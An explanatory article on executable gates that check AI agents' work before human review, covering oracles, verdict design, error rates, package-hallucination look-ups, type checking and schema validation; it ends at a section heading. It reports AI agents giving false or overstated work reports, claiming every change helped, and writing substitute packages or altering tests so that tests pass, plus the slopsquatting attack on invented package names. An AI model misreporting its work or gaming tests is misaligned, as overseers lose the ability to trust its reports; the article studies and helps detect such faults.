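# Executable checks on AI agents' work before a person approves it

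## What a gate is and how its quality is measured

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to work through a task in many steps. It edits files, runs commands, reads the output and chooses the next step, then hands the result to a person. In software, the result is often a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a shared code base, which someone responsible for the code merges or rejects.

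An *artifact* is anything an agent submits for approval, including code changes, configuration files, data records, deployment plans and written reports. A *fabricated artifact* is one that refers to something that does not exist, such as a software package nobody has published, or that reports an event or result that did not occur, such as a test run that never took place. Calling an artifact fabricated does not imply that the agent meant to deceive.

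A *gate* is an automatic check that an artifact must pass before it goes to the next check or to a human reviewer. Many programmers already use something similar on GitHub, where the owners of a code repository can make certain checks compulsory. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, nobody can then merge a pull request into the protected code until those checks pass. This rule applies only to merging, so a team that also wants to spare its reviewers from work that fails the checks runs them before asking for a review.

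Gates come before human review because agents produce artifacts faster than people can read them. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that review capacity was scarce even before agents added to the queue. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes the checking that users now do as tedious and manual.

A gate's verdict has to come from outside the agent. Jarmak recounts an experiment by Park and Choi in which an agent made 54 attempts to improve a piece of work and claimed an improvement every time. Measurement showed that 56 percent of the changes had no effect or made the work worse, yet a gate that relied on the agent's own verdict accepted all 54. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "gate" more loosely, applying the term "completion gates" to prompts that send an agent back to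 check its own work when it tries to finish. Those prompts sometimes help, but the agent is still the one checking. Without such prompts, the agents in that study followed only 6.2 to 13.6 percent of their file-editing turns with a recognised checking command before they edited again or stopped.

### Four kinds of fault

A bad artifact can be bad in several ways, and a check that catches one of them may be useless against the others.

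A *missing reference* points to a package, function, file or server that does not exist. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 pieces of code from five recent models and checked whether the packages named in the code were in the public registries, from which programmers install other people's code. Depending on the model, 3.6 to 5.0 percent of the package mentions were of packages that did not exist.

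A *malformed record* has the wrong structure, even if everything it names is real. An example is an order form with "next Tuesday" in a field that must hold a date in digits. Detecting one requires a *schema*, a machine-readable statement of which fields a record must have and which types and values they may take.

*Wrong behaviour* is harder to check for than a missing name or a malformed record. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a real working session in which a user wanted to see every finding rated high or critical. The agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000, but the page on the user's screen sent its own limit of 100 with each search, which overrode the new default. The agent did make the edit, but it didn't do what the agent had promised.

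A *false report* describes something that did not happen. In another of these sessions, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The healthy signal was real but came from an older version, and the new build had not yet started. Yang and colleagues examined 435 work reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24 percent of them. Complete fabrication seems to be less common than overstatement. They classified 339 claims, all from cases where a user had objected and the agent had backed down. Of these, 69.3 percent overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside real edits and passing checks.

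Only missing references and false reports make an artifact fabricated in the sense defined above. Different faults can occur together. In the search-limit case, the artifact behaved wrongly, and the agent falsely reported to the user that a refresh would now show everything.

### Where the right answer comes from

Every check compares a result with the right one, and whatever supplies the right one is called the *oracle*. Mughal and Bilal (2026) illustrate this in *LLM-Based Test Oracles* with a function that determines whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns "false" for 1900, nobody can call that correct without knowing that years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400. That rule is common knowledge, but for most real programs nobody has the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Software testers call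 this the oracle problem.

The choice of oracle limits what a gate can catch. Suppose a programmer had written the function with only the "divisible by 4" part of the rule, so that it returns "true" for 1900. A test generated from the function's present behaviour will expect "true" and miss the bug, whereas a test written from the calendar rule will expect "false" and catch it. Mughal and Bilal classify oracles by where their authority comes from. They distinguish seven sources, including a written specification, a separate implementation, an earlier version of the same program, criteria that a person supplies, and a language model's knowledge alone. Just over half of the 83 studies they reviewed use no specification to reach a verdict. They argue that the source limits how much an oracle can be trusted, but they describe this argument as conceptual and did not measure error rates for each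 source.

For some faults, a good oracle already exists. A public package registry is the definitive list of its own packages, so looking up a name there settles whether the registry lists it. For actions, the oracle is the state of the world afterwards. An agent can write that it has cancelled a booking when it hasn't, as *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) observes, and only the database shows whether the booking was cancelled.

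### Pass, fail and unresolved

A check may not finish because a registry fails to respond, a test machine runs out of memory, or a login expires. A gate with only two verdicts must then either reject the artifact because of the breakdown or pass it without completing the check. A usable gate therefore has a third verdict, *unresolved*, for a check that it could not complete.

The idea is older than AI agents. The manual of DejaGnu, a GNU testing framework, takes its verdicts from the POSIX 1003.3 standard. Under that standard, a test with an indeterminate result is "unresolved", and a person must review it. A test that did not run must also appear in the output as unresolved rather than be left out. Churilov's registry look-up applies the same principle to packages. It treats a response of 200 (success) as "exists", a 404 as "absent", and anything else, such as a timeout or a server error,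 as "unknown". To confirm that a package is absent, two separate look-up methods must both return a 404, in two rounds at least twelve hours apart.

In practice, systems often don't report a skipped check as a separate result. GitHub reports a skipped job as "Success", and the job does not block a merge even if the check is required. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same defect when it audited the checking programs of existing agent benchmarks, and excluded 35 tasks from one benchmark because that benchmark's software counted skipped tests as passes. *Discovery Agents for Real-Time Analytics* (Rossiello and Subramanian, 2026) describes a pipeline with a "quality gate" for generated code. Its sample validation report gives the overall status as "VALIDATED" but the runtime check as "false". Because that field is yes-or-no and the system runs the code only when sample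 data is available, "false" could mean that the code failed or that it never ran.

An unresolved artifact should stay where it is while the system repeats the check or calls a person. But a system that repeats a check until it passes, without counting the attempts, will let some bad artifacts through by luck. Jarmak cites a study by Ge and Zhang of automated builds in 1,960 open-source Java projects, where developers reran only 3.2 percent of builds, but 67.73 percent of those changed their outcome with no change to the code. Developers rerun the builds they already suspect, so the rate for builds in general may be different.

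### Counting a gate's mistakes

Two numbers describe how well a gate works. The *detection rate* is the share of bad artifacts that it stops. The *false rejection rate* is the share of good artifacts that it stops. Neither is worth much without the other, as a made-up example shows. Take 100 artifacts, 20 of them bad and 80 good, and three gates that always reach a verdict:

| Gate | Bad, stopped | Bad, passed | Good, stopped | Good, passed | Detection rate | False rejection rate |
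|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful gate | 16 | 4 | 8 | 72 | 80% | 10% |
| Rejects everything | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Passes everything | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0% | 0% |

The gate that rejects everything has a perfect detection rate but no value, because its result doesn't depend on the artifact and no work reaches the reviewer. The useful gate misses four bad artifacts, but only about 5 percent of the 76 artifacts that reach the reviewer are bad, compared with 20 percent without the gate.

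A simple score captures this. Yin and colleagues add the percentage of good cases that a check accepts to the percentage of bad cases that it rejects, and subtract 100. Since the acceptance percentage is 100 minus the false rejection rate, for a gate that always reaches a verdict the score is just

detection rate − false rejection rate.

The useful gate scores 70, and both of the constant gates score 0.

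Some gates do reject everything. Yin and colleagues had 19 models write checking programs for 222 tasks and tried the programs on 4,993 hidden cases already known to be good or bad. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79.2 to 96.3 percent of the bad cases but accepted only 21.1 to 70.2 percent of the good ones. In the records analysed for this purpose, which came from nine of the models, programs that rejected every case of their task produced 87.9 to 96.0 percent of all the false rejections. One such program, for a bank-card task, rejected all nine valid solutions because they used a harmless read-only query that the model had left off its list of permitted operations. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) reports a similar result for tests that agents write. The configuration that caught the most wrong patches, 88.57 percent, accepted barely half of the correct ones. Models wrote all these checks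 from scratch, so the figures do not carry over to a check as simple as a registry look-up.

Plain look-ups also make false rejections. Churilov withdrew 26 names from an earlier list of invented packages because the code behind them was correct. The earlier method had confused the name a Python program imports with the name under which the registry lists the package, which can be different.

The two rates also leave out how common bad artifacts are, which matters a good deal to whoever handles the rejections. In the table, 8 of the useful gate's 24 rejections are mistakes. If the same gate checked 1,000 artifacts of which only 20 were bad, it would stop 16 bad ones and 98 good ones, so 86 percent of its rejections would be mistakes even though neither rate had changed.

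Unresolved verdicts also need a counting rule. Yin and colleagues keep these cases in the totals but give no credit for them, so a check that crashes counts as failing to accept a good artifact or failing to reject a bad one. This is strict, but dropping the cases would be worse, because a gate that crashed on every difficult case would be scored only on the easy ones. In daily use, counting unresolved cases separately is more informative, because an artifact that the gate holds as unresolved has at least not reached the reviewer marked as passed.

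### Reading an artifact and running it

A *static* check reads an artifact without running it, while a *dynamic* check runs it and observes what happens. Import resolution finds out whether every package, module and function named in a piece of code exists. It can be static, since a program can extract the names and look each one up. Validation against a schema is also static. Running a test suite is dynamic, and so is *differential testing*, which runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and reports where their behaviour differs. A *dry run*, which reports what a deployment or command would do without doing it, doesn't fit neatly into either category.

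Registry look-ups and schema validation are executable checks even though the artifact itself never runs. A program carries them out from start to finish, the oracle is outside the agent, and the same artifact gets the same verdict as long as the registry or schema stays the same. Jarmak similarly lists schema validators alongside compilers, test runners and deployment probes as sources of execution evidence. A judgment of how good or sensible the artifact seems is not an executable check, whether a person or a language model makes it.

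Static checks usually need fewer resources than dynamic checks, which require a working copy of the environment. Jarmak recommends a fresh copy for every run, with limits on time and memory and normally no network access, because files left over from one attempt can change the result of the next. It is therefore common to run the less demanding checks first. *ForgeSystem* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for software that agents build to order, eliminating candidates with compilation failures or mismatched interfaces before the more resource-intensive verification begins. But reading the edited file alone would not have exposed the search-limit fault, because the problem lay in what another part of the program sent to that file.

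### What a pass is evidence of

A pass is evidence only about the property the gate checked, under the conditions in which it was checked. For example, attackers can register a package name that models tend to invent and put malicious code behind it. Churilov found one invented name to which this happened after the experiment. Once the name is registered, an existence check correctly passes, but it doesn't show that the package is safe to install.

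Jarmak notes that a test runner may return the code for success even when it finds no tests to run, so a well-designed gate also confirms that the expected number of tests ran. A pass applies only to the version of the artifact that was checked, so the gate has to run again if the agent changes even one line afterwards.

*Intent* is what the person who asked for the work wanted, as distinct from what a check tests. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, a user wanted changes added to an existing pull request. The agent merged the code, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a branch in the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the pull request had not changed even though the tests had genuinely passed.

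## Checking that packages and functions exist

Researchers use the term *package hallucination* for a language model naming a package that does not exist. This is about the easiest fault for a gate to detect, because it can look the name up in a public registry (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript). Most of the work and most of the mistakes come before the lookup, in determining which names to check.

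### From code to a list of names

Import resolution begins with a parser, a program that breaks code into its grammatical parts. The gate uses these parts to collect every import statement, which loads outside code into the program. It also collects install commands such as `pip install flask`, which often appear in scripts and instructions.

Searching the raw text for likely words is simpler but works badly. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a checker for code from small models that people can run on their own computers. An early version searched whole answers, including the English explanations, and reported words such as "github" and "python" as packages. When a user typed "Install requests, flask and pandas.", the checker reported "and" as an invented package.

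An extractor can also miss names. Churilov's extractor takes only the first package after each `pip install`, and it skips requirements files (lists of the packages a project depends on) and newer installers such as uv and Poetry. These omissions may make a study's measured rates somewhat too low. A gate has to read requirements files, because they are an obvious place for an agent to add a dependency.

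The gate then shortens each import to its first part, so that `sklearn.linear_model` becomes `sklearn`, and drops any that come with the language. The remaining names are those of *modules*, the units of code that a program loads, whereas a registry lists packages. A module and its package often share a name, but programs import the image-processing package `opencv-python` as `cv2`. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, point out that a snippet of code alone is not enough to determine which packages it needs.

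Checkers handle this with a list of known pairs. Churilov used a published list of about 1,157 import names, while Raj and Sahu wrote one with 24. Even a short list helps, because the same few names recur. Across 300 prompts, the 24-entry list was used 29 times, for only four different pairs.

### Looking up the names

The gate looks up each package name in the registry. A success code means the package exists, and a 404 means it is absent. The gate treats any other response as unresolved, as in Churilov's look-ups.

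It is easy to leave out that third verdict by mistake. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, built a detector that reports a probability instead of a yes or no. If the registry can't be reached, the detector reports 50 percent because the look-up gave no information. But when they labelled their test data, they counted a name as real if the request ended in an error. A gate with that rule would let through every invented package an agent named while the registry was down.

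PyPI normally returns a 404 for a private package that exists only on a company's own server, so the gate has to query that server too. If the login fails, the gate should mark the package as unresolved.

The check has to look up package and function names outside the agent's environment, because an import that works inside it may be loading a substitute that the agent wrote. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) gave agents software projects whose tests needed a package that the agents could not legitimately obtain, for instance because it was on a company server they could not reach. The agents were told to set up the project so that its tests ran and passed. In the baseline condition, the tests passed in all 16 runs for each of two models, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna. That was possible only if the agent had written a substitute for the package or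 changed the tests.

A registry look-up also avoids running the package's code. Python executes a module when a program first imports it. *Python Import as an Execution Boundary* (Chen and Li, 2026) examined 20 published vulnerabilities that take effect on import, and 14 of them allowed an attacker to run arbitrary code. These were flaws in legitimate packages, but a malicious package can run its code the same way when a gate tests it by importing it.

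The look-ups take little time. Churilov made 14,821 requests in two rounds, sending each host no more than one per second. The rounds took 81 and 66 minutes, with no server errors or refusals for sending too many requests. A gate usually has far fewer names to check. The programs that Hillah and colleagues collected import two or three outside packages on average, which would take a few seconds to check at Churilov's pace, or less if the gate stores earlier answers. The gate probably doesn't need Churilov's twelve-hour wait to confirm that a package is absent, since the agent can resubmit after a wrong rejection.

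### How often models invent packages

Spracklen and colleagues measured a baseline for how often models invent packages, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models. Commercial models invented 5.2 percent of the packages they named, and open-source models invented 21.7 percent. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59 percent.

Churilov gave the same prompts to the five newer models, which came out between October 2025 and March 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.63 percent of package mentions, but did no better than the best model of 2024. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate, 5.02 percent. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one whose weights are public, was at 4.80 percent, so the large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared, at least among leading models.

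This comparison is rough because the two studies collected package names differently. Spracklen and colleagues got many of theirs by asking the model which packages its code needed, while Churilov took them from the install commands and import statements in the answer. Both studies also used single answers, whereas an agent that tries to install an invented package gets an error and may correct itself before submitting its work. The rate of invented packages in agents' finished work could well be lower.

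How often models invent packages depends heavily on the task. Hillah and colleagues had six models write 1,134 programs for ordinary tasks with mainstream libraries, and none contained an invented package. When they wrote prompts that asked for obscure or made-up libraries, 244 of 600 programs contained one. Both they and Churilov tested Claude Sonnet 4.6. Churilov found an invented package in 5.11 percent of its Python answers, while Hillah and colleagues found none in the 189 programs it wrote for ordinary tasks. A team whose agents do routine work with well-known libraries should therefore expect the gate to catch few real faults and, because those faults are rare, a high proportion of its rejections to be mistakes.

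### Correct code that the look-up rejects

The corrections in version 4 of Churilov's study, published in November 2026, document false rejections in detail. Earlier versions compared names with fixed package lists from 2025. For version 4, Churilov re-examined the 3,445 names previously counted as possibly invented, checking those that survived a first screening against the live registries.

| What the name turned out to be | Number of names |
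|---|---|
| Text that the extractor had mistaken for a package name | 696 |
| A name that the registry's rules do not allow | 231 |
| The module name of a real package | 54 |
| A package that already existed when the model named it | 161 |
| Unresolved | 21 |
| An invented package | 2,282 |

About a third of the candidates dropped out. Although there were only 54 module names, they accounted for 144 to 207 mentions per model and were the largest correction to every model's rate. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 189 of the 1,394 mentions previously counted as inventions were correct import statements. The 161 packages that already existed show the danger of a stale list, since a gate that uses last year's copy of the registry will reject packages added since then.

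Other checkers made the same mistakes. In the ordinary programs that Hillah and colleagues collected, a look-up without a list of known pairs would have flagged only two names, `cv2` and `dateutil`, and both are correct. Raj and Sahu's system gave up on a model if its code still contained flagged packages after a retry. This happened in 79 percent of runs at first. Better extraction reduced that to 57 percent, and adding the list of pairs and updating the software reduced it to 30 percent. The prompts only partly overlapped between versions, so the exact drop is uncertain, but most of the early failures seem to have been caused by errors in the checker.

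The detection rate is harder to measure because researchers use the registry to decide which packages are invented. Hillah and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison detector, a plain look-up, scored 100 percent because the same look-up had produced the correct answers. A fairer test would check whether a look-up still works some time after the model has invented the name, when someone may have registered it.

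### Names that exist but are not safe

*Slopsquatting* is the attack mentioned earlier, in which someone registers an invented package name and publishes malicious code under it. Hillah and colleagues trace the term to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation in April 2025. Anyone with an email address can register a package on PyPI or npm, and according to Churilov neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

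The attack depends on models inventing the same names repeatedly, which they do. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten reruns in 43 percent of cases and in none in 39 percent. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented, 54 of which differ by one character from the name of a registered package.

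Few invented names have been registered so far. Of the 2,282 in Churilov's study, 25 had a real registry entry about six months later. At least one contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the files of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders who wanted to stop attackers from using the names. An existence check run at that point would still have stopped 98.9 percent of the invented names, but it would have let the malware through.

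Publishing the names did not visibly attract attackers. Churilov's list of the names that all five models suggested was accidentally public for about six months. In that time, one of its 104 names was registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 names not on the list. With groups this small, only a large effect would have been detectable. Previously used names are also a risk, since at least 23 of the package names the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

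One way to catch such packages is to check their metadata, the information a registry holds about each package. Hillah and colleagues flagged packages that were less than 180 days old and had only one release, no named author or almost no description. This added ten flags, all for two packages that they do not claim are malicious. The share of flags that were correct fell from 95.6 to 91.5 percent, and the share of invented packages detected stayed at 88.1 percent. However, the test could not have shown a gain, because it counted every registered package as genuine.

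Raj and Sahu report a much larger benefit. Of their checker's 179 flags, 90 were for names that PyPI lists and a plain look-up would have passed. A classifier flagged them for suspicious metadata. Raj and Sahu describe them as low-quality lookalikes of well-known packages, but six of the names, which account for 54 of the 90 flags, may have been used correctly. The most common, with 36 flags, is `pil`, and a correct program writes `PIL` to import the image package Pillow. The other five, `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`, are also the correct module names of real packages. In an install command, these names could fetch the wrong package, but in an import statement they are correct, and Raj and Sahu do not count the two cases separately.

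The problem comes from a security precaution. Their checker uses its list of known pairs only after a 404, so that an attacker who registers a package called `cv2` can't pass it off as OpenCV. As a result, the checker doesn't use the list for a correct import if someone has also registered the module name as a package. Churilov's rule seems better suited to a gate. It translates a name that appears only in import statements, but takes a name in an install command literally, because the installer will fetch exactly that package.

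The classifier may also be more complex than necessary. Raj and Sahu found that a hand-written rule, based on whether the package had a listed maintainer and a link to GitHub, did as well as the classifier. The test sets had only 2 to 12 invented names per model, so neither result is very firm. New legitimate packages often lack the same details, and the checker can keep flagging them for months.

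A gate can also check packages against a database of known malicious ones, such as OSV, which Churilov used to find the 23 names with a history of malware. This catches a package only after someone has reported it. A stricter gate would use an approved list, passing only packages that someone in the organisation has already accepted and sending all others to a person. This would stop a malicious package on the day it appeared, along with every legitimate package the organisation had not used before. Neither Hillah and colleagues nor Raj and Sahu tested such a list, so the size of the gain is unknown. Reviewers' workload would depend on how often a project adds new packages.

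### Functions and arguments

A package can exist and still lack the function that a program calls. One example comes from Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*. A model wrote `tf.Session()`, which was the normal way to start a computation in the first version of the machine-learning library TensorFlow but fails in the second. The oracle therefore has to be the version of the library that the project actually uses. (Deployment files contain invented arguments too, but a dry run is the more natural check for those.)

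A *type checker* can find many of these faults without running the program. It works from declarations, often in separate files called stubs, which list a library's functions, the arguments each one accepts and the type of value it returns. Suppose a program contains this line:

`cv = CountVectorizer(stop_words='english', punctuation_pattern=r'\W')`

The type checker looks up the declaration of `CountVectorizer`, finds no argument called `punctuation_pattern` and reports an error. It also records the type of `cv` so that it can check later uses. The two type checkers in the study are mypy, which relies mainly on types that programmers have written into the code, and Pyright, which infers more of them.

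Miranda-Pena and colleagues had six models solve three sets of Python problems that require outside libraries, then ran the answers against tests. They counted four kinds of error as invented library features: missing modules, failed imports, missing attributes (such as a function that a library does not have) and type errors, which include wrong arguments. Pyright flagged 14 to 85 percent of the programs that had these errors, and mypy flagged 3 to 70 percent, depending on the model and the problem set. The best result was on DS-1000, a set of data-science problems that uses only seven libraries, and the worst was on BigCodeBench, which uses 139.

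False alarms also varied widely. On DS-1000, 73.1 percent of Claude 3's programs ran without an error. Pyright flagged 70 percent of the faulty programs, and 61 percent of its flags were correct. If "faulty" means that the program failed to run, Pyright wrongly flagged about 16 percent of the working programs, which a team might accept. On the third problem set, ODEX, Pyright flagged 82 percent of GPT-4's faulty programs, but only 43 percent of its flags were correct. Since 43 percent of all GPT-4's programs there failed to run, random flags would have been correct just as often. The problem set may partly explain this, because many ODEX answers are functions that return nothing, which type checkers readily flag.

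A program with an invented feature can thus be flagged for an unrelated reason. To measure how often this happens, Miranda-Pena and colleagues manually examined 200 failed programs from each problem set. They also judged whether any static tool could plausibly have caught the fault.

| Problem set | Flagged by mypy or Pyright | Flagged for the right reason | Within reach of a static tool |
|---|---|---|---|
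| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| ODEX | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The difference between the first two columns matters because an agent usually gets the error message back and tries to fix the code. If the message is about another problem, the agent can fix that and resubmit, and the program will then pass with the invented function still in it. Accidental flags also explain how Pyright's best detection rate, 85 percent, can be higher than the estimated ceiling of 77 percent. That estimate is based on human judgement. Two people labelled a third of the cases and agreed about nine times out of ten on whether a static tool could have caught the fault.

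Python makes the job difficult because a value's type can depend on what happens when the program runs. In pandas, a library for working with tables, an operation may return one type of object for a single column and a different type for two. Type checkers also fail to track values inside small functions passed to other functions, a common style in data science. Stubs can also be too vague. NumPy's `random.choice` needs a one-dimensional list of options, but the stubs do not specify this, and neither tool reported an error when a model gave it a list of pairs. Some errors depend entirely on the data, as when a filter removes every row of a table and the next step fails on the empty table.

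Some of the remaining cases are not inventions. On ODEX and BigCodeBench, more than a third of the errors arose because the task description was unclear about the input or the expected output, and better type checkers would not help with those.

The models in this study were old or small: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 and three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Newer models may make fewer of the simple mistakes that type checkers catch best, so the percentages may not carry over to current agents. The running times are more likely to carry over. On average, mypy took 1 second per program and Pyright took 2.5 seconds. A language model, o3-mini, took 4 seconds to judge whether a program would run, and it caught between 2 and 78 percent of the invented features. Miranda-Pena and colleagues also built a grammar from library documentation that can restrict what a model writes. This technique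 is more common with structured records.

Whole projects are harder to check than short programs. Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue in *SetupX* that a static check for missing imports does not show that software is usable. According to figures Matter quotes from their study, 90 percent of the projects passed Pyright's check for missing imports, but only 38 percent passed a check that actually imported the packages. Chen and Li found a similar drop when they tested Pyright on known bugs. It reported all 48 missing imports in programs they had cut down to the essential lines, but only 12 of 21 in the original packages.

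Chen and Li also ran Pyright after the developers had fixed the bugs. The warning disappeared in only 18 of the 48 short programs and in none of the 21 packages. Many of the fixes worked by making the program handle a missing package, for instance by loading it only when needed, so the import stayed in place. A gate that requires zero warnings would reject these fixes, but one that blocks only warnings introduced by a change would let most of them through.

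Ordinary checks can't detect fabricated functions in some libraries. *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026) covers agents that write scripts for chip-design software. The software's Python interface, PyAether, makes every function name available, including names with no working function behind them, so an agent can call a fabricated function, see no error in its own test and fail later. The solution was a checker that uses rules from the documentation to look for fabricated functions, wrong argument names and other mistakes. It flagged none of 158 correct scripts, which is consistent with a false rejection rate of up to about 2 percent on similar scripts.

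## Checking records against a schema

Agents also submit work that is not code, such as a database entry, an invoice record or a *tool call*, which is a request to another program (a booking system, say) to do something. Each is a list of named fields and their values, usually in JSON, a text format that most programs can read. A program called a validator checks the record against the rules in a schema and reports any it breaks. Validators can also check cloud resource configurations and files that an agent submits as evidence of its work.

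### What a validator checks

Programmers write schemas in JSON Schema, a standard language, or with a Python library such as Pydantic. *Gecko* (2026) describes a typical validator for tool calls. The validator checks that the call contains every required field and no undeclared ones, and that each value has the right type, such as number or text. It also enforces limits on size and length, lists of permitted values, and patterns that text must follow.

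Other rules link fields, for example by requiring a count to equal the number of items in a list. Verma (2026) points out in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* that such rules in Pydantic have no counterpart in JSON Schema, so a program has to check them once the record is complete. Validators also differ in strictness. Pydantic ignores undeclared fields by default, while Gecko's validator rejects them.

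Suppose an agent that handles refunds for an online shop submits this record, in which every field is required:

| Field | Rule | Agent's value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| order_id | "ORD-" and six digits | ORD-482913 | Pass |
| reason | "damaged", "late" or "wrong item" | damaged | Pass |
| order_date | A date | 2026-11-03 | Pass |
| delivery_date | A date no earlier than order_date | 2026-11-06 | Pass |
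| refund | A number above 0 and up to 500 | 38.50 | Pass |

The record is valid, but the agent invented the order number, which the shop never issued. A million order numbers fit the pattern, and the schema doesn't show which of them the shop has used.

### Which rules models break

Verma tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models that were given the schema only in their instructions. Pydantic rejected 1,126 of 3,997 attempts, or 28.2 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the rejected attempts, and the other eight models had a combined rejection rate of 9.3 percent.

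Most of the faults were superficial. In 60.5 percent of the rejections, the model had put the record inside a code fence, the backticks that mark a block of code. Another 23.4 percent broke a length limit, and 11.2 percent did not match a required pattern. All 2,875 records that reached the checks on rules linking fields passed them, although the instructions had stated those rules.

Many of these rejections were arguably false. Of the 681 fenced records, 327 were valid once Verma removed the fence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke length limits 18 times, and all 18 records passed under higher limits. Some of its notes, for instance, had 251 to 315 characters where the limit was 250. A gate can avoid many such rejections by removing fences before it validates and enforcing length limits only where a later program needs them.

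When a record failed, Verma's system returned the error message to the model and allowed up to three more attempts. These retries fixed 679 of the 704 records that had failed at first, but they added model calls. Each question needed at least three calls, one for each of three records. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 9.36 calls per completed question, while the other models used between 3.1 and 3.8.

A retry repairs the form of a record, and Verma did not test whether the values were true. If the refund agent had invented a five-digit order number, the error message would have led it to add a sixth digit.

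### Constrained decoding

Software can also prevent most of these faults while the model is writing. A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are short pieces of words, numbers or punctuation. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one. *Constrained decoding* rules out the tokens that would break the schema before the software picks. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) states the rule formally. In simpler notation, the new probability of a token v is

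q(v) = p(v) / Z if v fits the schema, and 0 if it does not.

Here p(v) is the model's original probability for v, and Z is the sum of these probabilities over all the tokens that fit. Suppose a price must be a number, and the model gives 60 percent to a quotation mark (which would start text), 30 percent to the digit 4 and 10 percent to the digit 5. The software removes the quotation mark and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.4, so 4 now has 75 percent and 5 has 25 percent.

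Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested constrained decoding with five small models on 14 tasks. It made all of the models' records valid, compared with between 78.6 and 100 percent of each model's records without it. XGrammar, a program for constrained decoding, took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a schema and slowed most of the models by less than 4 percent. Outlines, another such program, took an average of 2 to 5 seconds per schema.

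Large schemas can still cause problems. *ExtractBench* (2026) found that the constrained modes of commercial providers support only part of JSON Schema and reject some schemas outright. With a 369-field schema for company financial reports, none of the records were valid. It therefore makes sense to run the validator even when using a constrained mode, especially as it needs no model calls.

### Valid records with false values

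When constrained decoding works, the validator almost always passes the record because the software has already applied the same rules. Passing is then very little evidence that the values are true. In one of Chavan's tasks, models had to call one tool to search the web and another to send an email. The smallest model called only the search tool, and its record was valid because the schema allowed a single call. Another model called both, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

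Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, measured the effect on a larger scale, mostly with older open models that extracted data from emails. Enforcing the schema, rather than only including it in the prompt, reduced outright failures from 1,597 to 18. But wrong values and extra fields rose from 14,171 to 20,652, partly because records that would have failed outright now counted as valid records with mistakes. The number of completely correct records hardly changed, from 7,791 to 7,646.

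*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a source, a question and a schema, and compared every value in each answer with the correct one. The sources were Wikipedia passages, scanned documents and recorded meetings. The models received the scans and recordings as text, so the scores do not depend on how well a model processes images or audio. The table shows which model got the most values exactly right for each kind of source.

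| Source | Best model | Valid records | Exactly correct values | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Images | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 83.7% |
| Audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | 46.4% |

The exact score is harsh. "United States" counts as wrong if the expected answer is "American", as do correct items in the wrong order, and an invalid record scores zero. Even in the last column, which gives credit for partly matching words, the gap between valid records and correct values is large. Some errors are hard to spot. For example, a model wrote "25 to 35" for a product's target age when the age given in the meeting was 15 to 35. When Singh and colleagues enforced the schema for three models on the audio records, the share of exact values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

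In a transaction, a false value can do harm as soon as another program acts on it. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, had four open models turn 300 restaurant orders into records, using a menu of seven items. An order counted as correct only if every detail was right. An "unsafe acceptance" meant accepting an order that the restaurant should not carry out, because something was unavailable or conflicted with the customer's allergy or diet. With the schema enforced, the results were:

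| Model | Valid records | Correct orders | Unsafe acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

In one case, a customer with a peanut allergy asked for satay noodles, and Gemma accepted the order. The unsafe acceptance rates are percentages of all 300 orders, but only 120 called for a refusal or a question, so the models handled those 120 worse than the percentages suggest. The orders were artificial and the models fairly weak, so we can't infer much from the rates about how a current model would perform in a real restaurant. But they show that a validator can give four models the same perfect score even when one of them is almost always wrong.

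### Required fields that lead models to invent values

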